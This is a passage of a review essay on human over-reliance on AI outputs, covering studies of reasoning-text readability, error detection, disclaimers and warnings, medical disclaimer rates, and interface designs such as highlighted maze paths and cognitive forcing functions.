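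The right answer is C, though B is the natural choice because it contains the distance. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". The model still gave the length of a sprint without B, presumably because the length was in the problem.

On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 10 times. People evidently shared an idea of how the reasoning worked, but it was usually mistaken.

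The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% about Qwen3. They could partly follow DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but Qwen3's text led them to the wrong sentence slightly more often than guessing would have. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference may partly reflect which questions the researchers happened to include.

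A fair objection is that C is filler, and that deleting it may change only what the model writes next. The models solved all 15 problems, and Levy and colleagues did not test whether any deletion changed the final answer. With or without C, the model would almost certainly have multiplied 3 by 3 by 60. A participant who chose B misjudged why the model mentioned the distance at that point, but may still have understood how it reached 540 metres.

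Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss a cause when the same information appears elsewhere in the reasoning. In a problem about sheep, people most often chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This was a sensible choice, because the model multiplied Seattle's number of sheep by four in the target sentence. The choice counted as wrong because deleting the sentence made no difference, but the model had repeated the same fact just before the target.

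However, apparent filler sometimes affects what the model writes later. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model began with "Okay, let's see." After working out the total of $64, it wrote "Wait, is that right?" With the opening sentence deleted, the model skipped this check and went straight to its conclusion. The check was unnecessary here because the total was correct, but on a harder problem a check could change the answer.

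*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites research by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, who found that a few sentences in a model's reasoning have a disproportionate effect on the final answer. These include sentences that set up a plan, which a reader might dismiss as filler.

A more relevant test would make targeted changes to the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), the text is more plausibly connected to the model's decision when such changes reliably alter the answer. The result from Levy and colleagues is good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence leads to the next, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge what produced the answer.

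Lim and colleagues asked 50 participants, recruited in university classes, to choose the step that led most directly to the final answer in texts written by GPT-5. Agreement between participants was low, from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants who chose different steps can't all have found the most important one, although some texts may have had several that mattered equally.

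In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned long reasoning texts into interactive diagrams. Eighteen people described the model's strategy more accurately with the diagrams than with the raw text, and found the task less demanding. But the strategy they described was the one in the text, and Felder and colleagues don't claim that it matches what happened inside the model. If the text is unfaithful, a good diagram helps people understand reasoning that did not produce the answer.

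### Finding errors in the argument

People do better when they only have to check the argument, though they miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, followed by an AI system's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step or added either a contradiction or a detail that was not in the picture or description.

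Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they have to think of a missing step themselves. The low rate for missing steps is worrying because they were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six AI models. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case it was reasonable not to report it.

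All participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. People who read a chatbot's reasoning in everyday life aren't asked to check for errors, so they may catch fewer than the participants did.

People who missed an error in the reasoning agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 and 4.21 out of 7. Those who reported the error averaged 3.30. Trust in the system followed the same pattern, averaging 3.12 among people who missed an error, 3.23 among those who read sound reasoning and 1.99 among those who reported the error.

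One might conclude that people stop checking once they agree with a verdict. Park and colleagues are careful not to claim this, and their more detailed results suggest a different explanation. Half of the verdicts matched the judgement of human annotators and half contradicted it. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error:

| Verdict | Sound reasoning | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
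|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the annotators | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
| Contradicts the annotators | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |

When the verdict contradicted the annotators, participants mostly disagreed with it too, and they reported more errors of every kind, including errors that did not exist. They were no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, and their sensitivity to contradictions was if anything lower (a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 when the verdict matched the annotators). Disagreeing with the verdict seems only to have made people more willing to report errors. This is still a practical problem, because people missed 45% of the contradictions behind verdicts that matched the annotators, compared with 18% of those behind verdicts that did not.

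Confident wording may work in a similar way. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of texts with confident wording, 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 50.4% of those with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". These averages appear to include texts without errors, so confident wording may simply have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one. It had no significant effect on their ratings of trust or agreement.

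Sun and colleagues found that adding a sentence about certainty to the reasoning affected trust. Participants saw answers to factual questions, with reasoning that ended in a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt, or neither. They accepted 96% of the answers after a statement of confidence, 91% with neither, and 84% after a statement of doubt. The researchers had added these statements regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

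Flawed reasoning lowered acceptance less than one might expect, from 94% of answers when the reasoning was correct to 86% when it contained a factual or logical error. In Sun and colleagues' example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places the city in California. Accepting this answer isn't over-reliance, because the answer is right and many participants presumably knew where Miami is. If the other questions were similar, the experiment shows that flawed reasoning can keep some people from accepting a right answer, but it doesn't show whether reasoning helps them catch a wrong one.

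### Formats that help and formats that people like

Some participants in that experiment asked for reasoning in separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. Others wanted a summary first, with the full version available if they needed it. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of displaying the reasoning (immediately, after a short delay, or when the participant clicked a button) and found no significant difference. With only 22 or 23 people per group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

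Lim and colleagues compared six formats that differed more. They had GPT-5 solve each problem in every format and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant looked at one problem in all six formats and tried to find the step with the error, if there was one.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct texts | Preferred overall |
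|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller questions, solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

(The remaining participants had no overall preference.)

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people prefer structured formats but check plain reasoning better. The difference in how many errors people located in plain reasoning and in a plan followed by a solution is large enough to take seriously, even with so few participants. The evidence for the preference is weak, since it was 13 people against 11. The evidence on false alarms is almost as weak, because each participant judged each format only once. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 false alarms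 in 26 correct texts and 5 in 24.

The formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not account for the whole gap. But a plan could plausibly make checking harder. The reader has to compare the plan with the solution as well as check each step, and may mistake an error in one for a difference in wording.

In one experiment, highlighting passages to make reasoning text easier to read helped people recognise right answers, but it could also make wrong answers more convincing. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) summarises this earlier experiment.

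### When the reader knows something the AI does not

A model's reasoning can pass every check and still lead to a wrong answer if the model lacked an important fact. Readers who know that fact should give the reasoning less weight. Chen and colleagues tested whether readers do this by having 752 people act as hiring managers.

Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula using all three scores, with the most weight on personality fit, determined whether hiring the candidate was the right decision. The AI received only the education and experience scores. Participants judged 20 candidates using the same two scores, then another 20 using all three. Before the second round, the researchers told them that the AI did not have the personality fit score.

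For each candidate, participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw only the recommendation, after an animation with the words "AI is thinking". The others also saw reasoning that was either brief (about one paragraph) or extensive (about three).

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
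|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, two scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, three scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the third score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

With the third score, people followed the AI less often, as they should have, but those who saw its reasoning still followed it about four percentage points more often than those who did not (p < .001 for both brief and extensive reasoning). The two lengths had almost the same effect. Chen and colleagues describe this as higher trust, though they measured whether people followed the AI, which is reliance.

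The third score made everyone more accurate, but it helped people less if they saw reasoning. The shortfall was 2.0 points with brief reasoning (p = .042) and 3.2 points with extensive reasoning (p = .002). People who saw extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit, so "crowds out" is a strong phrase. Part of the shortfall also has a harmless explanation. In the first round, the AI was more accurate than people working alone, so following it more often made people slightly more accurate and left less room for improvement in the second round.

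The agreement figures combine right and wrong recommendations, so they alone don't show that seeing the reasoning made people accept more errors. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, people also accepted more of the AI's answers overall when they saw its reasoning text.

The reasoning in the hiring experiment was also more polished than raw reasoning text. For the extensive version, Chen and colleagues had an AI model rewrite Gemini's reasoning to give three reasons for the final decision, in the first person and as if it were still working out what to do. The result reads like live deliberation, but it argues only for a decision already made and leaves out the doubts and false starts that raw text often contains. Summaries in commercial products may well be similar, and readers would have the same trouble telling them from live deliberation. But the experiment provides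 little evidence about how people respond to thousands of words of raw reasoning, and its comparison of lengths covers only the step from one paragraph to three.

Experienced recruiters might behave differently from these participants, who worked with invented scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could resist the AI's reasoning because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or could find it more persuasive if it used the jargon of their field.

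## What warnings about errors change

Participants in the hiring experiment followed the AI less often once they had a third score and knew that the AI lacked it. That warning was more specific than the ones people usually see when they use AI assistants, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A general notice like this is easy to display and true of the system as a whole, but users can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

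### From noticing a warning to acting on it

A warning can help only readers who notice it, understand it, decide that it applies to the answer they are reading, and act on it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, finds much the same sequence in earlier research on warnings. A general warning is short and clear, so people who are new to it should notice and understand it. But it fails to convince them that it applies to the answer they are reading, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike, while a plausible explanation gives them a reason to believe that specific answer.

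Readers who take the warning seriously can either accept fewer answers or check more of them. When the system is usually right, readers who simply accept fewer answers will usually reject more right ones than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a reader who used to accept them all now rejects a quarter of them at random. On average, that reader avoids 5 wrong answers but loses 20 right ones. Checking can do better because it can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they are able to check and the check exposes the error.

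Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish reliance from scepticism and verification, which studies of warnings often conflate with reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, though the comparison can miss an error. Reliance can fall without verification if people reject the answer.

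All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. So when a warning fails to change reliance, researchers rarely know whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

### Medical students and ChatGPT's standard warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always explained why the other diagnosis was correct. Only one of the two groups saw a prominent copy of the warning with the feedback. Students could then change their diagnosis.

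They changed it in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with the warning. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of changing in the two groups and equals 1 when they are the same, was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59).

That interval is too wide to show that the warning had no effect. If students change 15.3% of diagnoses without a warning, the interval ranges from changing roughly 8% to changing roughly 32% with one. The warning could have halved or doubled the students' use of the advice, and this experiment might not have detected either effect. The paper's title claims that "warnings fail", which is a stronger conclusion than the data support.

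The students also followed little of the advice. Their weight of advice, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already so low that further warnings would have little effect.

The comparison with 0.30 is rough because the students had only two diagnoses to choose from. A student can't move part of the way, so each decision presumably scores 0 or 1, and the average is the share of diagnoses that changed. The reported standard deviation, 0.36, is what zeros and ones with this average would produce. In studies where the advice is a number, people can compromise, and many small compromises raise the average.

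Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to include the features of both diagnoses, so students had good reason to keep their first diagnosis, but switching to the other was not a mistake either. The experiment therefore measures how readily students take advice, not whether they rely on it too much.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it.

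The warning may have made students a little more willing to argue with the AI's advice without changing how often they took it. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who did not see it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .059).

### Three interventions on logic questions and jars of beans

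Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning on people who followed much more of the advice. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each of two photographed jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad, and paid a small bonus for accuracy.

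One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. The other three saw it with one of these changes:

- Disclaimer: every reply ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the model might not know the full context.
- Uncertainty highlighting: red or pink marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them.
- Withheld answer: the reply argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

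Bo and colleagues calculated three ratios, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of good advice that people followed.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that people did not follow.
- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is RLR ÷ (1 − RSR), or how often people followed good advice relative to bad. A value of 1 means they followed both equally often.

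The results for the logic questions were:

| | RLR | RSR | ARR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

(The values of d′ and c follow from the published ratios, with RLR as the share of good advice accepted and 1 − RSR as the share of bad advice accepted.)

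Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (p = .04). People who saw it followed less bad advice and, if anything, more good advice, so their sensitivity rose while their criterion, or general readiness to accept advice, hardly changed. Highlighting and withheld answers also led people to reject significantly more bad advice. With both, they followed less good advice too, but not significantly less. Highlighting changed the criterion much more than sensitivity.

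In the jar task, people could move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues tried three definitions of following it. Each cell gives RLR, RSR and ARR in that order:

| | Any real movement | More than halfway | Almost all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.91, 0.15, 1.07 | 0.80, 0.39, 1.32 | 0.47, 0.68, 1.45 |
| Disclaimer | 0.91, 0.22, 1.17 | 0.74, 0.47, 1.38 | 0.39, 0.79, 1.91 |
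| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.93, 0.23, 1.20 | 0.80, 0.42, 1.37 | 0.30, 0.77, 1.34 |
| Withheld answer | 0.67, 0.43, 1.18 | 0.45, 0.55, 1.01 | 0.34, 0.67, 1.03 |

No intervention in this study significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, under any definition. The disclaimer (p = .03) and withholding the answer (p = .005) both lowered the overall weight of advice. Some people who had to finish the calculation themselves apparently did not, and so lost good advice along with bad. With highlighting, people still moved towards good advice but adopted it completely less often.

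The top row also shows a weakness of the appropriate reliance ratio. The ratio rises from 1.07 to 1.45 as the definition of following advice becomes stricter, although the people and their estimates are the same. A ratio of two acceptance rates tends to grow when both rates fall, so an intervention can raise it just by making people accept less advice. The d′ values are a useful check on this, and for the logic questions they lead to the same conclusion about the disclaimer.

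The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. The result comes from two logic questions and is the only significant one among 12 comparisons of the appropriate reliance ratio. None of the p-values in the table exceeds .5, even where two groups have identical scores, which suggests that the tests were one-sided. A two-sided test would give the disclaimer a p-value of about .08. The interventions also did not significantly change how many questions people got right in their final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with the AI's advice, but would have reached 62.1% if people had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had given it.

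Across all the groups answering logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had decided correctly (p = .02). The disclaimer helped in one respect, because people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence from bad advice than from good (p = .04). Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but it did not make them noticeably better at judging it.

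### Why a disclaimer might work in one experiment and not the other

The two experiments may not disagree. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of bad advice from 56% to 44%, an odds ratio of about 0.62. This ratio is well inside the interval Kıyak and colleagues reported, so the medical students in their experiment could have responded just as strongly without the experiment detecting it.

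If the difference is real, the simplest explanation is that a warning can have a larger effect when people follow more of the advice to begin with. Without a disclaimer, people accepted more than half of the bad advice on logic questions, whereas the medical students changed about one diagnosis in seven.

Another possible explanation is that some advice was easier to check. Someone who reads "remember to verify" can check an LSAT answer against the text of the question. People can check little against a photograph of a jar, and the medical cases were designed to support both diagnoses. This explanation fits the finding that the disclaimer improved judgement on logic questions but only reduced movement towards the advice on jars. It fits less well with the time people took. The disclaimer group's time was the closest to that of the group given ordinary advice, so any extra checking must have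 been quick.

The wording differed too. Kıyak and colleagues used a line that many of the students had probably seen before, while Bo and colleagues used a less familiar first-person sentence that appeared in the reply itself and included an instruction. An experiment that showed the same people both wordings, on problems with known answers, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Lower trust without less influence

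A longer warning can make people more sceptical of AI in general without protecting them from a particular text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 Americans read an article, which for most was a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the text and the researchers edited it. Some people saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Before reading it, others saw a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes state falsehoods.

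Participants then rated how much they agreed with claims such as the one that tax cuts for high earners would benefit all of society. Spearing and colleagues call these ratings misinformation reliance, but they measure belief, since nobody had to act on the article.

The standard notice had no significant effect on this belief score (p = .64) or on general trust in AI-generated information (p = .11). For belief, the data were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one, which is better evidence that the warning failed than a wide confidence interval would be. For trust, the data barely favored either possibility. The longer passage lowered trust in AI, but its readers were still just as influenced by the article.

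In a second experiment with 620 people, a longer version of the passage again lowered trust but did not significantly change belief (p = .07). A different message, shown after the article, summarised criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. This correction reduced the article's influence (p = .008) but was not significantly more effective than the general passage. The beliefs of people who saw both the passage and the correction did not differ significantly from those of people who had never read the article.

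Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted AI didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. If so, the general warning made people sceptical but didn't help them identify the errors. The correction gave them the knowledge they lacked, but somebody first had to know that this article was misleading. A company that knew which of its chatbot's answers were wrong could fix them instead of adding corrections.

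Blanchard and colleagues conclude from such studies that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they reviewed. They find more promise in warnings that describe where a system tends to fail. In a 2023 study they cite by Cabrera and co-authors, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A warning like "this system often misreads blurred images" still doesn't identify the wrong answers, but it narrows the search for them more than a general warning does.

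Blanchard and colleagues note that studies of warnings about risky subjects have generally covered only one subject, such as medicine, so they can't show whether people check medical answers more carefully than, say, answers about films.

### Teaching people when to be careful

Brief education can change which questions people say they would ask ChatGPT. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a trial with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched a short animation about asking it health questions, some saw images with a similar purpose, and a control group saw neither. The 592 people in the analysis then rated on a 5-point scale how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems.

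For higher-risk problems, the average intention to ask ChatGPT was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For lower-risk problems, the education made no significant difference (p = .80). People had evidently learned more than a general distrust of ChatGPT, which would have lowered both ratings. However, they were reporting intentions, probably soon after learning what the researchers recommended. The education also addressed only whether to ask ChatGPT, so it would not help someone spot a wrong answer to a question that seemed low-risk.

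Even after much longer training, people can still be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for one of two groups, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

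### Whether people stop noticing repeated warnings

People who see the same warning with every answer may stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. This is a sensible worry about AI disclaimers, because a regular user might see the same line thousands of times. Bo and colleagues share this worry, which they call alarm fatigue, and expect disclaimers to work best for new users or in tools that people use only occasionally. But their participants saw the disclaimer four times in a session of about ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last.

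Measuring habituation would require following the same people over weeks of ordinary use, and none of the experiments described here did that. Kıyak and colleagues' null result might reflect habituation, if students had already learned to ignore the warning line, but it might equally reflect the students' low use of the advice.

In a small survey from August 2026, Todkar found that the placement of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Fifty-two people read short passages about finance, medicine or AI, which had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had none. They then rated the disclaimer's influence on a 5-point scale. These results don't support the paper's claim to have found evidence of habituation, or the claim in its subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence".

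Average ratings of the disclaimer's influence ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and the 3.12 came from passages with no disclaimer. If people report moderate influence from a disclaimer that isn't there, the question is not measuring influence. Todkar's evidence that people overlook banners is that, for passages about AI, the average was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without a disclaimer. One participant wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence. That reaction is plausible and worth testing, but the survey did not compare anyone's confidence with their accuracy.

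A larger survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), gives mixed results for a different reason. It showed 115 people 15 invented exchanges between a patient and a medical chatbot. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven replies with disclaimers, and from 41% to about 88% across the eight without. The researchers did not randomise the disclaimers or keep their wording constant, so other differences between the replies could explain any pattern.

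The content of the advice seems to have mattered more than the disclaimer. Among the replies with a disclaimer, the one that led the most people to seek a second opinion said that heartburn is never dangerous, which 77% of participants thought was inaccurate. The one that led the fewest people to seek one gave advice about a rash that 86% considered accurate. People who can tell that advice is bad don't need the disclaimer, and the survey does not show that it helped those who couldn't.

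### How often chatbots still give medical disclaimers

Many models now include such warnings in their answers less often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. These statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025.

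The starting point for the decline in disclaimers comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the averages hide large differences between models. One Google model from 2024 included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's own results. Google's 2025 model gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The four models from that year average about 10%, which is still a decline but a smaller one.

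The count also left out advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) included it and found a very different result. The study sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The advice was more urgent for more urgent symptoms.

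The most recent large count, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), found the same split. Of 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions, about 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified, while 85% recommended professional help. A third of the prompts took the point of view of a clinician, who has less need of such a disclaimer or referral.

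Disclaimer rates vary so much between studies that no single figure describes current chatbots. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* (2026), GPT-4o gave explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. Differences in model version, question wording and the definition of a disclaimer could contribute to the gap.

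Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a statement that the model is not one, because the reader can act on it and the doctor can correct a wrong answer. But when nearly every answer includes this advice, it doesn't help the reader identify the wrong ones any more than ChatGPT's standard notice does. Any variation in its urgency reflects how serious the symptoms are, not how likely the model is to be mistaken, so a confident wrong answer about a mild rash would recommend a doctor without urgency.

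Companies may have commercial reasons to drop disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the experiments on deceptive explanations, told James O'Donnell that removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the chatbots more (*AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*). This is an outside researcher's interpretation, and it assumes that disclaimers worry people. The trials of ChatGPT's notice give little reason to believe they do.

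A disclaimer may not protect a company much. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

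## Interface features meant to reduce over-reliance

A general warning to check answers does not make them easier to check. Designers can also change the task itself, for instance by making answers quicker to check, having people give their own answer first, or marking the part of an answer most likely to be wrong. Whether such features work depends partly on why people accept answers without checking them.

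### Deciding whether to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh, often without noticing, whether checking an answer is worth the time and effort, and if it isn't, they accept the answer unchecked.

The paper gives this account in words, but a rough formula shows what follows from it. A person checks an answer when

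p × k × b > v

The terms are:

- p is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be wrong.
- k is the chance that checking would lead them from a wrong answer to the right one.
- b is what getting the right answer is worth to them.
- v is the verification cost.

Suppose someone expects one answer in five to be wrong, checking always leads to the right answer, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

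An explanation that makes the answer easier to check lowers v, the effort of checking, so people check more. A convincing explanation also lowers p, the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, so people check less. If the explanation is convincing but hard to check, only p falls, and people check less than they would have without it. More accurate systems lower p too. When only one answer in a hundred is wrong and the same 50 cents is at stake, checking is worth half a cent on average, so people who check less as systems improve aren't necessarily being careless.

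### Mazes with easy and hard explanations

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

Some people saw only the AI's suggested exit from the maze, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. Another group got the path in words ("left, up, right, up..."). In one experiment with hard mazes, each right answer earned either 1 cent or 50 cents.

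The table shows how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were under the first condition than under the second:

| Maze | Conditions compared | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No explanation, highlighted path | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium | No explanation, highlighted path | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Hard | No explanation, highlighted path | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
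| Medium | Written directions, highlighted path | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Hard | Written directions, highlighted path | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Hard | 1 cent, 50 cents | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

(The paper doesn't name the unit of its estimates. These figures treat them as log-odds, which their size suggests.)

The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but readers had to trace them square by square, which is much of the work of solving the maze. People who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes much of the work of doing the task. For example, a list of calorie estimates for each ingredient does little to help someone check the estimated total for a photographed meal, because checking the list takes as much guesswork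 as estimating the total.

In hard mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate overall. It seems to have helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Most suggestions were right, so people would probably have done worse if they had only become less willing to accept them.

The evidence that explanations help more in harder tasks is weaker. The interval for easy mazes is so wide that the path could have made a large difference there, and the intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap heavily. The comparison with written directions is also flawed because the researchers recruited that group later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

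In another experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong. The colour change is less useful as a design, because developers who could detect a system's mistakes this reliably would correct them.

People were also willing to pay for explanations that were easy to check. Seventy-six participants repeatedly chose between full pay without an explanation and lower pay with one. Out of 100 credits, worth 10 cents, they gave up about 19 more credits for an explanation that highlighted a path than for one that gave written directions.

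Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two similar ones with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early when no large effect appeared. They suspect that even the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy because people could skim for key words. They may be right, but text from AI assistants is more like a Wikipedia passage than a maze.

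### Making people think before they accept

An explanation that is easy to check doesn't help people who never look at it. Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that interrupt quick judgements and make people think as they decide, like the checklists and pauses doctors use before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 people.

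Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. An attentive person could notice the error because the missed ingredient was in the photograph but not in the list.

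Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs were:

- Answer first: people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- Wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- On request: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

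These are the results for choosing which ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
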